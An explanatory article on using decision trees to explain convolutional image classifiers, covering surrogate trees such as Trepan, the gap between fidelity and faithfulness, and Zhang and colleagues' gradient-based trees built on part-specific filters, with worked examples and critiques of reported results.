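# Decision trees as explanations of convolutional networks, and whether regularisation makes them more faithful

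## What it means to explain a convolutional network with a decision tree

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "school bus". Its output depends on weights, often millions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the scores fit a collection of labelled images. A person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about why a particular photograph scored highest as a cat. A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests that ends in a label, and a person can follow it by hand. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to explain neural networks by building a tree that gives the same answers as the network, or nearly the same, and reading the tree instead. This explanation is useful only to the extent that the tree describes the network correctly.

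### From an image to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, the notes to Stanford University's CS231n course, gives the example of a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which is stored as 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel). The network's first layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter covering 5 by 5 pixels and 3 colours, for example, has 75 weights. The network slides each filter over the image, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the weights. The sums from all positions form a new grid called the filter's feature map. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one part of the image responds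 to the same edge anywhere else.

Two fixed operations usually follow. ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative values to zero. Pooling shrinks each map, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. In the Stanford example, twelve filters produce twelve 32-by-32 maps, which pooling reduces to 16 by 16. Practical networks stack many convolutional layers, and each filter takes all the feature maps of the layer below as input. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer below. The example has one such layer, which turns the 3,072 numbers left after pooling (coincidentally the same count as in the input) into ten class scores. The network's label is the class with the highest score.

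Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lecture 5* of the same course that convolution and pooling extract features, and the fully connected layers predict scores from them. Many tree methods start between these two stages, taking the output of the last convolutional layer and describing how it leads to a class.

VGG-16, a network from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group that researchers often try to explain, has about 138 million weights. According to *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), it takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, has up to 512 filters in a layer, and outputs 1,000 class scores.

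### How a tree classifies, and how CART grows one

A test in a decision tree usually compares one feature of the input with a threshold. The input goes left if the feature is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, and further tests follow until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) gives an example with two conditions: if the weather is sunny and the wind speed is low, play tennis.

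Finding the best possible tree for a set of data is computationally hard, so most algorithms settle for a greedy search. The standard one is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the training examples in a single node. It tries every feature and every threshold, keeps the split that separates the classes best, and repeats the procedure inside each of the two new nodes. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity. For a node in which class *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the examples,

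Gini impurity = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

The impurity is 0 when every example in the node belongs to one class, and 0.5 when half the examples belong to each of two classes. The gain from a split is the impurity of the node minus the impurities of its two children, each weighted by the share of the node's examples that the child receives.

Suppose a node holds 50 cats and 50 dogs. One split sends 40 cats and 10 dogs to the left, and 10 cats and 40 dogs to the right. Both children have an impurity of 0.32, so the gain is 0.18. Another split sends 30 cats and no dogs to the left, leaving 20 cats and 50 dogs on the right. Its gain is about 0.21. If the tree stopped there, either split would mislabel 20 animals, but CART chooses the second because it produces one pure group.

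CART never revises an early split in light of later ones. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) point out in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* that such algorithms give no useful guarantee about the finished tree's classification loss.

### Fitting the tree to the network's answers

A decision tree normally learns from true labels, but a surrogate tree learns from the labels that a trained network assigns. A researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, records its label for each, and grows the tree from these inputs and labels. If the network mislabels a dog as a cat, the correct answer for the tree is "cat". The surrogate is global, so one tree has to cover the network's whole range of inputs, whereas a local explanation covers a single image. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats single-tree approximation as a separate family of methods. *Understanding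 with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) compares surrogates to the toy models used in science, but notes that a surrogate simplifies another model rather than a phenomenon in the world.

The idea goes back to the 1990s. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced Trepan, an algorithm that uses the network to label artificial inputs as well as the training data. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data lower in the tree because each split divides the examples. Trepan can add more because a trained network can label any input. It generates inputs that satisfy every test on the path to the current node, drawing each feature's value at random from its distribution in the training data, and obtains the network's label for each. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples, real or artificial, before choosing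 each split.

Trepan also has its own rule for where to grow next. It expands the node *n* with the highest value of

reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network already agree. Its tests are richer than CART's, too: a node can require, say, that at least two of three conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes to keep them readable. They compared them with trees from C4.5, a relative of CART, which they fitted to the true labels. All figures are percentages on test data.

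| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Trepan tree accuracy | Trepan tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The Trepan trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The richer tests alone do not explain this. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which uses the same kind of test but learns from the true labels, and it was less accurate than Trepan on every task.

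The networks were tiny by present standards. Each had a single layer of at most 40 hidden units, the inputs had between 13 and 64 features, and none of the tasks involved images. Hada and colleagues argue that the close agreement reported in the 1990s came from very small problems, in which a tree trained directly on the data did almost as well as the network. Trepan's results support this on votes and protein-coding DNA, where C4.5 came within four points of the network, but not on heart disease, where the gap was 13.5 points. Still, success on these tasks is weak evidence about a network with 138 million weights.

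A larger tree can match a network more closely, but it soon becomes too large to read. A full tree ten levels deep has 1,023 tests. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) fitted trees to the layers of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and found that accuracy rose steeply with depth at first and began to flatten beyond ten levels.

### Why the tests are not about pixels

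The tree can take raw pixels as input. For VGG-16 that would mean 150,528 features, and a test would compare a single value, such as the red value at row 80, column 112, with a threshold. Such a test has no stable meaning, because a pixel that shows part of a dog in one photograph may show grass if the dog moves slightly to the left. The tree therefore needs separate branches for the many arrangements of pixels that make up one class. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) concludes that when one category is spread over many paths, listing the path for a given image explains little.

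Accuracy also suffers. Hada and colleagues call trees that test only one feature at each node "wholly inadequate" for inputs like pixels, which are numerous and correlated.

The alternative is to have the tree test the outputs of the network's filters. Averaging each feature map into a single number gives 512 features for the top convolutional layer of VGG-16. Each roughly measures how strongly a pattern is present, regardless of where it is in the image. The patterns are also easier to name near the top of the network. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the top layer because filters there tend to represent parts of objects, whereas filters in low layers usually describe textures. A person can understand a test on a filter that responds to beaks. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) simplifies further by treating each filter as a logical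 symbol that is true or false for a given image, which is known as binarisation.

This convenience has drawbacks. Filters in ordinary networks often respond to more than one part of an object. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes how a single filter may respond to both the head and the tail of an animal, so the name "head" would be only partly right. Some methods therefore change the training so that each filter responds to one part, and others base the tree's tests on named concepts, such as "wheel" or "striped", instead of single filters. A tree over filters also explains only the layers above them. It can show that a strong response to beaks leads to the label "bird", but not how the network gets from pixels to that response.

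### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same label. For a tree *T*, a network *f* and a test set of *N* inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs *x* with *T*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *N*

The true labels do not appear in the formula. Take ten images, five of cats and five of dogs.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
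| True label | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Network | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat |
| Tree | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat |

The network is wrong on images 5 and 10, so its accuracy is 80%. The tree repeats both mistakes and adds one on image 4, so its accuracy is 70%. The tree and the network disagree only on image 4, so the tree's fidelity is 90%. A second tree that labelled all ten images correctly would be a better classifier but a worse description of this network, because it would not reproduce the network's two errors and its fidelity would be only 80%.

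The tree can be wrong only where the network is wrong or where the two disagree, so the tree's accuracy is at least the network's accuracy plus the fidelity minus 100%. An accurate tree may still be a poor copy of the network. On the promoter task, Trepan's tree matched the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%).

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, write that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" that the model performs. However, their method requires only the ability to run the model and observe its output, so it can establish only that the tree's labels match the model's on the inputs tested. The tree and the model may arrive at the same labels in different ways.

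Zhang and Zhu describe a network that judged whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. When people masked the mouth or pasted in another one, the score hardly changed, because the network was relying on other facial features that tend to appear with lipstick. Suppose a surrogate tree for this network had a top test about the lips. It might agree with the network on nearly all ordinary photographs, and so have excellent fidelity, while giving a false reason for the network's decisions. A reader would then trust the network to judge lipstick by looking at the lips, which it does not do.

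A tree is faithful to a network if the reasons it gives are the ones the network uses. Fidelity measures this only partly. Low fidelity shows that the tree misdescribes the network somewhere, but high fidelity doesn't show that the two share the same reasons.

### What a regulariser does

Everything so far takes the network as given and tries to fit a tree to it. A researcher can also work from the other side and train the network so that a tree will fit it more easily. The tool for this is a regulariser, a term added to the quantity that training minimises. In the notation of Schaaf and colleagues, training looks for weights *W* that minimise

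Σ *E*(*y*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ, *W*)) + λ · Ω(*W*)

The first term is the sum of the network's errors over the training examples. Ω is the regulariser, and the number λ sets its weight. When λ is zero, training minimises only the errors. As λ grows, the network becomes less accurate but has more of whatever property Ω rewards.

Regularisation is usually used to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data and does badly on new data. The two most familiar regularisers both favour small weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, Σ|*w*|, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, Σ*w*². They act differently on weights that are already small, because training pushes each weight towards zero in proportion to the slope of the penalty. Under L2 the slope is 2λ*w*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, so the push is 4λ on a weight of 2 but only 0.02λ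 on a weight of 0.01. Under L1 the push is λ on both. L2 therefore shrinks large weights and leaves many small ones in place, while L1 drives weights that contribute little to zero, or very near it. A network with many zero weights is called sparse, and each of its units depends on fewer inputs.

Sparsity might suit a decision tree, since each of the tree's tests usually involves one feature. Schaaf and colleagues used an L1 penalty to encourage sparsity, together with a second term, and found that small trees could then closely approximate their networks. Those networks were fully connected rather than convolutional, and they used tabular data.

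Such a result raises two separate questions. Does the tree give the same labels as the network, and for the same reasons? And if a regulariser improves the match, has the explanation improved, or has the network changed? Suppose a hospital has a network that classifies scans, and the best readable tree agrees with it on 80% of them. Engineers retrain the network with a regulariser, and a new tree agrees with the new network on 95%. The second tree is a better description, but of a different network. If the hospital switches to the retrained network, it gains an explanation that fits the network it uses, though the regulariser may have made that network less accurate. If it keeps the original, it has learned nothing more about how that network classifies scans.

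## Trees built from the network's gradients over object parts

The surrogate trees described so far learn from a network's labels. Zhang and colleagues instead use quantities inside the network to build a separate tree for each category. For each training image of a bird, for example, they calculate how much each filter in the top convolutional layer adds to the score for "bird". They then group images with similar patterns of contributions, and join small groups into larger ones until they have a tree. Each node represents a decision mode, which is a pattern of filter contributions shared by a group of images. If the network recognises standing birds mainly by their heads and flying birds mainly by their wings, the tree should have a node for each.

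Each node in these trees contains a weight for each filter, rather than a threshold test as in a CART tree. The weights show which parts of the animal count towards the score and by how much.

### Tying each filter to one part

A filter's contribution is hard to interpret without knowing what the filter responds to, and an ordinary filter often responds to several things. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the network with a regulariser called the filter loss, which encourages each filter to respond to one part of one kind of object. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the loss in detail.

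Suppose a filter's feature map has *n* rows and *n* columns. The part may be at any of the *n*² cells or missing from the image, which makes *n*² + 1 possibilities. For each one, the method has a template, a grid that shows the ideal feature map. The template for a given cell has its highest value, τ, at that cell. The values fall with distance and soon turn negative, reaching a minimum of −τ. The template for a missing part is −τ everywhere. To score a feature map against a template, the method multiplies the two grids cell by cell and adds up the products.

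If the activations of a 3-by-3 map add up to 9 and are all in one corner, the map scores 9τ on that corner's template. Moving half of the activation to another corner reduces this score to zero, because activation there has a negative weight. No other template gives the divided map a higher score. A map with two distant peaks therefore fits no template well, unlike a map with one peak.

The filter loss converts the scores to probabilities and combines them:

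*p*(*x* | μ) = exp(score of map *x* on template μ) / *Z*(μ)

Loss = −Σ *p*(μ) Σ *p*(*x* | μ) log [*p*(*x* | μ) / *p*(*x*)]

The outer sum runs over the *n*² + 1 possibilities μ, which all start out equally likely, and the inner sum runs over the feature maps *x* from the training images. *Z*(μ) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between feature maps and part positions, which measures how much can be learned from a map about where the part is, so lowering the loss raises the mutual information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that lowering the loss also favours filters that are active for only one category and filters that are active in only one place on each image.

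The training images don't need part labels, because each filter comes to respond to a particular part during training. The method assumes that every image contains a single object and that a pattern repeated across an object is a texture, not a part.

The modified network also has a mask layer. It finds the strongest cell in a feature map, multiplies the map by that cell's template, and sets negative results to zero, which erases activity far from the peak. The mask changes the network's structure and is not a regulariser, so its effect should be distinguished from that of the loss.

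Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested both on VGG-16 with six kinds of animal from PASCAL VOC Part, a dataset in which people have outlined each animal's parts. On average, a filter's active region overlapped its best-matching part by more than 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, in 49.5% of images for ordinary filters and 77.0% for the modified ones. They also measured how much the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head varied from image to image, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Lower values mean that the filter responds more consistently to the same part.

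| VGG-16 on VOC Part | Variation in distance to landmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.139 |
| With an extra ordinary convolutional layer | 0.125 |
| With an extra layer and masks | 0.094 |
| With an extra layer, masks and the filter loss | 0.096 |

On this measure, the extra layer and the masks account for the whole improvement. The filter loss had a clearer effect on the activity that reaches the mask, raising the share near the peak from 0.370 to 0.566. The regulariser concentrates each filter's activity, but the architecture is partly responsible for the tidy, part-like filters.

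The templates also restrict which parts a filter can learn, because their values fall off evenly around a single peak. In a later paper, *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues, including Zhang, report that these filters represent only "ball-like areas". The filters cannot represent parts with more complex shapes, or regions without a definite structure, such as the sky behind a bird.

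### A linear function for each image

The next step is to express the score in terms of the filters. The fully connected layers compute weighted sums, with ReLU operations in between. For any one image, each ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Once we know which ones do which, only weighted sums remain, and these combine into a single weighted sum:

*y* = Σ *g*(*h*,*w*,*d*) · *x*(*h*,*w*,*d*) + *b*

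Here *x*(*h*,*w*,*d*) is the activation of filter *d* at row *h* and column *w*, and *y* is the network's score for the category, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The weight *g* is the gradient ∂*y*/∂*x*, which measures how fast the score changes with that activation. The constant *b* is the rest of the score. Zhang and colleagues take the product of *g* and *x* as the activation's contribution to the score.

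The equation is exact for the image in question, but another image may activate different units and so have different weights. The method therefore has to begin with single images.

A feature map has many cells, so Zhang and colleagues reduce each filter to one activation and one weight. The activation is the sum over the map, and the weight is the average gradient over the map. They divide the activation by the filter's typical activation to make filters comparable, and multiply the weight by the same number so that the product is unchanged. This gives the shorter form *y* ≈ **g**ᵀ**x** + *b*, with one entry per filter in **g** and in **x**. Finally, they divide **g** by its length, so that only its direction matters, and divide *y* and *b* by the same number.

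They justify the reduction by noting that a filter trained with the filter loss has only one peak. It is still an approximation, because it replaces the gradient at the peak with the average gradient. Suppose a 2-by-2 map has a single activation of 6, with a gradient of 0.5 there and 0.1 in the other three cells. The exact contribution is 6 × 0.5 = 3, but the average gradient is 0.2, so the reduction gives 1.2. Dividing by the length of **g** removes an error that affects all filters equally, but not one that varies between filters.

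### Merging images into decision modes

The tree begins as a root with one leaf for each training image of the category. Each leaf holds its image's **g** and *b*. The algorithm then merges two nodes directly below the root by making them children of a new node, which it attaches to the root. It repeats this until no merge improves the tree.

Each new node needs weights that suit all the images below it. The algorithm first finds the direction of length 1 that has the highest total cosine with the images' own directions. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.) It then decides which filters to keep. It looks for a set of filters, and a constant *b*, that minimise

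average of (**w**ᵀ**x** + *b* − *y*)² + λ · (number of filters kept)

where **w** is the common direction with the dropped filters set to zero. The penalty λ keeps the explanation short by favouring nodes with few filters. This is the same idea as an L1 penalty on a network's weights, but here it simplifies the tree and leaves the network alone.

To choose which nodes to merge, the algorithm uses an objective *E* that rewards telling the category apart from others and penalises having many modes:

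*E* = [Π *P*(*x*ᵢ) / Π *Q*(*x*ᵢ)] · exp(−β|*V*|)

*P*(*x*ᵢ) = exp(γ*ĥ*(*x*ᵢ)) / Σ exp(γ*ĥ*(*x*ⱼ))

Both products run over the training images of the category. *P* belongs to the current tree and *Q* to the starting tree, and |*V*| is the number of nodes directly below the root. *ĥ*(*x*ᵢ) is the score that image *i* gets from the weights of its best-matching node. The sum in the second formula covers all the training images, including those of other animals, so *P* is high when the tree scores birds higher than everything else. The constant γ is one divided by the network's average score for images of the category.

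Zhang and colleagues set β to 1. Each merge removes one node, which adds 1 to log *E*, and any drop in the sum of log *P* is subtracted from that. A merge is therefore worthwhile if it divides the product of the probabilities by less than *e*, or about 2.7. Of these merges, the algorithm takes the one with the largest gain per image covered. Like CART, it is greedy and never undoes a step, but it works from the leaves up.

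### A worked merge

Suppose a network for birds has three filters, for the head, the torso and the feet. Two images have these values, with *b* = 0 for both:

| | Direction **g** | Activations **x** | Score *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| Image 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1, 2, 1) | 2.2 |

The cosine between the two directions is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so they are good candidates for a merge. The new node's direction is their sum, (1.4, 1.4, 0), scaled to length 1, which gives (0.71, 0.71, 0). The feet filter has a weight of zero, so removing it does not change the direction.

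With these weights, each image scores 2.12. Setting *b* to 0.08 raises both scores to 2.2, exactly the network's score. If the scores of all other images stay the same, *P* does not change, and the merge increases log *E* by the full 1.

However, the merged node gives slightly inaccurate contributions for the parts, even though it reproduces the score exactly. In image 1, the network's own gradient gives the head 1.6 and the torso 0.6, so the head accounts for 73% of the total. The merged node gives the head 1.41 and the torso 0.71, which reduces the head's share to 67%.

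Now suppose a new image arrives with **g** = (0.28, 0.96, 0) and **x** = (1, 2, 1). The root has two children: the merged node, and another node with weights (0, 0.6, 0.8). The algorithm compares the new image's **g** with each. The cosine is 0.88 for the merged node and 0.58 for the other, so the image goes to the merged node. Below it, the cosine is 0.80 with image 1 and 0.94 with image 2, so the path ends at the leaf for image 2. Each step gives a more specific account of the new image:

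| Source of the weights | Head | Torso | Feet | Torso's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged node | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 | 67% |
| Leaf for image 2 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0 | 73% |
| The new image's own gradient | 0.28 | 1.92 | 0 | 87% |

A network has hundreds of filters, several of which may respond to the same part. A person assigns each filter to one part, and the part's contribution is the sum of its filters' contributions. Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters by hand for the dataset with the most categories. For their other two datasets, they assigned each filter to the nearest landmark. The only landmarks on the bird dataset CUB200-2011 were the breast, forehead, nape and tail, so a filter that responded to wings or feet had to be assigned to one of those four. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found such filters in a network for the birds in VOC Part, where they assigned 11.5% of the filters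 to wings and 5.8% to feet.

### Results on four networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 and three smaller convolutional networks: AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S. They used three datasets with marked animal parts. ILSVRC Animal-Part has 30 kinds of animal, VOC Part has six, and CUB200-2011 has 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, which they treated as a single category. Each network learned only to distinguish one kind of animal from other random images.

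The trees are more than a hundred layers deep, and the second layer consists of the nodes directly below the root. To evaluate a layer such as the tenth, Zhang and colleagues removed the layers between it and the root, then attached its nodes directly to the root. The table shows the averages for VGG-16 on ILSVRC Animal-Part.

| Part of the tree | Nodes | Accuracy (%) | Error in score | Fit of filter contributions |
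|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd layer | 4.8 | 94.4 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| 5th layer | 31.6 | 89.0 | 0.064 | 0.30 |
| 10th layer | 69.1 | 88.7 | 0.063 | 0.36 |
| 50th layer | 236.5 | 88.6 | 0.049 | 0.52 |
| 100th layer | 402.1 | 88.7 | 0.034 | 0.65 |
| Leaves | one per image | 87.8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The network was 96.7% accurate. The error in score is the average gap between the tree's score and the network's, as a fraction of the range of the network's scores. The fit compares two versions of each filter's contribution, one from the node's weights and one from the image's gradient. It is the smaller divided by the larger, or zero if they have opposite signs. In the worked merge, the fit for each image would be about 0.87.

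The leaves would fit perfectly whatever the network had learned. Zhang and colleagues average the fit and the error over the category's training images, each of which has its own leaf. The leaf's weights are the image's own gradient, so the fit compares the gradient with itself and always equals 1.00. The leaves amount to a lookup table of the training images. Fit on new images would have been more informative, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

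Near the top of the tree, the second layer has about five nodes, few enough for a person to study. Zhang and colleagues write that they are more interested in these general modes than in the detailed ones near the leaves. But the contributions fit worst at this layer, at 0.23. The other networks had higher second-layer scores, between 0.33 and 0.47, but in every case the fit was lowest at or near the top of the tree. For VGG-16 on CUB200-2011, it was 0.21 at the second layer and only 0.37 at the hundredth layer, where the tree had 430 nodes.

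Some of this misfit may be harmless. When a node drops a filter, it sets that filter's contribution to zero, so the fit is zero too, even if the filter hardly mattered to the network. A node that drops hundreds of minor filters could therefore have a low average fit but still describe the important filters well. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many filters the nodes keep, or the fit for those filters alone, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from dropped filters and how much from merging images that the network treats differently.

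The small error in score, only 0.052 at the second layer, does not show that the contributions are right either. The worked merge had no error in score and still got them wrong. The algorithm fits the constant *b* and the choice of filters to the network's scores, and has no term for matching each image's contributions.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy falls towards the leaves even though the fit improves. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method looks for modes only among images of the target category. When a photograph of something else enters the tree, it still goes to the node with the most similar direction. With thousands of leaves, one probably resembles the photograph by chance, and the tree then applies weights meant for a picture of the animal.

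Zhang and colleagues do not report fidelity, or how often the tree and the network agree, but for a choice between two labels the accuracies set limits on it. The two disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. On ILSVRC Animal-Part, VGG-16 was wrong on 3.3% of images and the second layer of the tree on 5.6%. If the tree made all the network's errors too, they would disagree on 2.3% of images, and if it made none of them, on 8.9%. Fidelity was therefore between 91.1% and 97.7% at the second layer and, by the same reasoning, between 84.5% and 91.1% at the leaves. Despite their perfect fit, the leaves cannot have agreed with the network more often than the second layer did.

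Sometimes the tree was more accurate than the network. For VGG-M on CUB200-2011, the tree's second layer reached 97.2% accuracy and the network 96.0%, so the tree did not reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

The task was also fairly easy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the birds in CUB200-2011 from random images using just one filter of a modified VGG-16. They classified an image as a bird if the filter's strongest activation passed a threshold. The average accuracy over all the filters was 82.4%, so the tree's results on birds, 91.5% for its second layer and 85.3% for its leaves, are less impressive than they look.

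### Removing a part and measuring the drop

The fit score relies on the gradient to measure each filter's contribution. Zhang and colleagues also report a test that doesn't rely on the gradient. They set the activations of all the filters for one part to zero, reran the rest of the network, and compared the drop in the score with the contribution that the tree assigned to the part. On CUB200-2011, the average error was 0.013 of the network's average score at the second layer and 0.009 at the hundredth. The breast had the largest error, 0.028 at the second layer, and the forehead the smallest, 0.004.

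These figures look far better than a fit of 0.23, partly because they cover four parts rather than hundreds of filters, so errors within a part can cancel out. They may also look better because the formula averages the signed difference between the tree's figure and the measured drop. If the tree's figure for the breast is 0.2 too high on one image and 0.2 too low on the next, the average error is zero. The removal test is in principle the better of the two measures, but it may hide large errors on individual images.

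The two tests can also give different results for the network itself. Suppose the score is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5) and both activations are 1. The score is 0.5 and each gradient is 1, so the gradient method assigns each activation a contribution of 1, with a constant of −1.5. But removing either activation lowers the score by only 0.5, to zero. The results differ because the gradient describes the network's behaviour near this image, and removing an activation is a large enough change to make the ReLU output zero.

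*Feature Attribution from First Principles (2025)* considers methods that divide a model's output among its inputs and satisfy a few natural conditions. For a linear model, all of these methods give the gradient multiplied by the input. For other models, they give that product plus a remainder, which can differ between methods. A non-linear network therefore has no single correct set of contributions, and a tree that matches the gradient perfectly matches one reasonable definition of them.

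Removing a feature also requires choosing what to put in its place. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a network normally cannot run without a feature unless it is retrained. Researchers therefore substitute a baseline value such as zero, which the network may process as a real observation. For example, setting a beak filter to zero gives the same value as a hidden beak, and the network's response to that combination may reveal little about how it handles ordinary birds.

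Zhang and colleagues do not compare their removal results with a random baseline, which makes the results harder to judge. If most parts contribute little, even a poor estimate of a part's contribution could be within a few hundredths of the true value. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which studies vision transformers (image networks that are not convolutional), includes such a baseline. It removes parts in order of their claimed contributions, or adds them back in that order, and compares the effect with that of a random order. Its method beat the random order by 15.7 points for removal and 16.7 for adding back, while the best competing methods beat it by 12.0 and 10.4.

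### What the tree needs from the network

To place a new image in the tree, the algorithm must run the network forwards to get the score and backwards to get the image's gradient, **g**, which it then compares with the nodes. The tree therefore cannot classify an image without the network. Zhang and Zhu state that this is intentional, since the tree is meant to explain the network's prediction.

This makes the tree's accuracy hard to compare with that of a surrogate tree. Trepan's trees predict the network's label from the input alone, whereas the path through this tree already depends on the network's processing of the image. A person also cannot follow the path by hand, because nobody can tell from a photograph whether its gradient is most similar to a given node's.

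The gradient for an image already explains the network's handling of that image better than any node can. The tree adds a summary, showing that the network handles one group of birds in much the same way and another group differently, which no single gradient could show. This summary is the tree's main contribution, so the low fit at the second layer is a problem.

### Which network the tree explains

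The tree describes a network that Zhang and colleagues modified for the purpose. They gave the top convolutional layer the filter loss and the masks, put a second layer of the same kind on top, and trained the new layer and the fully connected layers from scratch. This had a cost even before they built a tree. In the experiments of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, an ordinary VGG-16 and a modified one had these accuracies on single animals:

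| VGG-16 accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC Animal-Part | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| VOC Part | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| CUB200-2011 | 98.9 | 96.5 |

On each dataset, the modification more than doubled the error rate. The modified network was more accurate than the ordinary one when a single network had to distinguish six animals (91.6% against 89.7% with a standard training loss), but the tree experiments all used networks for single animals. Larger tasks would raise another difficulty, because each filter represents only one category. The top layer of a standard VGG-16 has 512 filters, so in a task with 1,000 classes, many classes would have no filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer when there are many categories, unless the layer has many more filters.

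The filter loss also does not suit residual networks such as ResNet50, which rely on skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. A single feature map then contains patterns from several filters, so pushing it towards one part makes less sense. Zhang and colleagues left residual networks out of their tests for this reason. Shen and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 with the earlier method to compare it with their own, and the network's accuracy on single animals from VOC Part fell from 97.8% to 93.3%. For DenseNet-121, which also has connections that bypass layers, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.6%. Shen and colleagues did not build trees for either network.

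### The case for gradients

Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with distillation, in which a tree learns to reproduce a network's outputs. They object that distilled trees are mainly for classification and don't explain predictions in terms a person would recognise, such as object parts. They also argue that a tree built from gradients "reflects CNN predictions more directly and strictly".

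This argument has some merit. In the lipstick example, the gradient would show large contributions from filters for other parts of the face, if those filters were named correctly, whereas a tree fitted only to the labels could miss them. But the argument is strongest for a single image and weakens with each merge. At the second layer, the tree's contributions are far from the gradients that were supposed to make it strict. Zhang and colleagues also do not build a distilled tree for the same networks, so their results can't show which kind of tree describes those networks better.

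They call the tree an approximate explanation for two reasons. First, the filter loss can tie a filter to a part only roughly because it learns without marked parts, and on a few difficult images the filter may respond to something unrelated. Second, each node deliberately leaves out minor filters to keep the explanation short. Averaging the gradient over each feature map and then averaging directions over a group of images introduce further error.

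None of the experiments tests whether the regulariser makes the tree more faithful. Zhang and colleagues do not report a tree for the same networks without the filter loss, although the merging algorithm would run on ordinary filters, since it needs only an activation and a weight for each one. A fair test would train the network with the same extra layer and masks, with and without the loss, and compare trees with equal numbers of nodes on new images and on the removal test. The loss might improve the fit, because reducing a filter's map to a single number discards less information when the map has one peak. Or it might only make the filters easier to name, without changing the fit.

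## Trees over binarised filters and named concepts

A tree built from gradients depends on the network to classify every image. A simpler approach is to turn each image into a short list of features from a hidden layer, then fit an ordinary tree to the network's labels. The features may be on/off ("the crowd filter is active") or graded ("the crowd filter's activation is 9"). Once the network has computed them, a person can follow the tree by hand. The network needs no special training, so the tree can describe a network that is already in use.

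### From feature maps to rules

ERIC, the system that Townsend and colleagues built, works in four steps. It first reduces each filter's feature map to its L1 norm, which is simply the total activation because ReLU leaves no negative values. ERIC then binarises the filter by comparing this number with the filter's own average over the *n* training images:

filter *k* is on for image *i* if ‖*A*ᵢₖ‖ > θₖ, where θₖ = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*A*ⱼₖ‖

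Here *A*ᵢₖ is the feature map of filter *k* on image *i*, and the sum runs over all the training images *j*. In the third step, ERIC fits a tree to the network's labels with a variant of C4.5 that uses Gini impurity. The tree stops growing at a set depth, or when a branch would receive less than 1% of the images at the node above it. Finally, ERIC turns each path into a rule and simplifies the rules by merging them. If "crowd and wall" and "crowd and no wall" both lead to "street", ERIC merges them into "crowd, so street".

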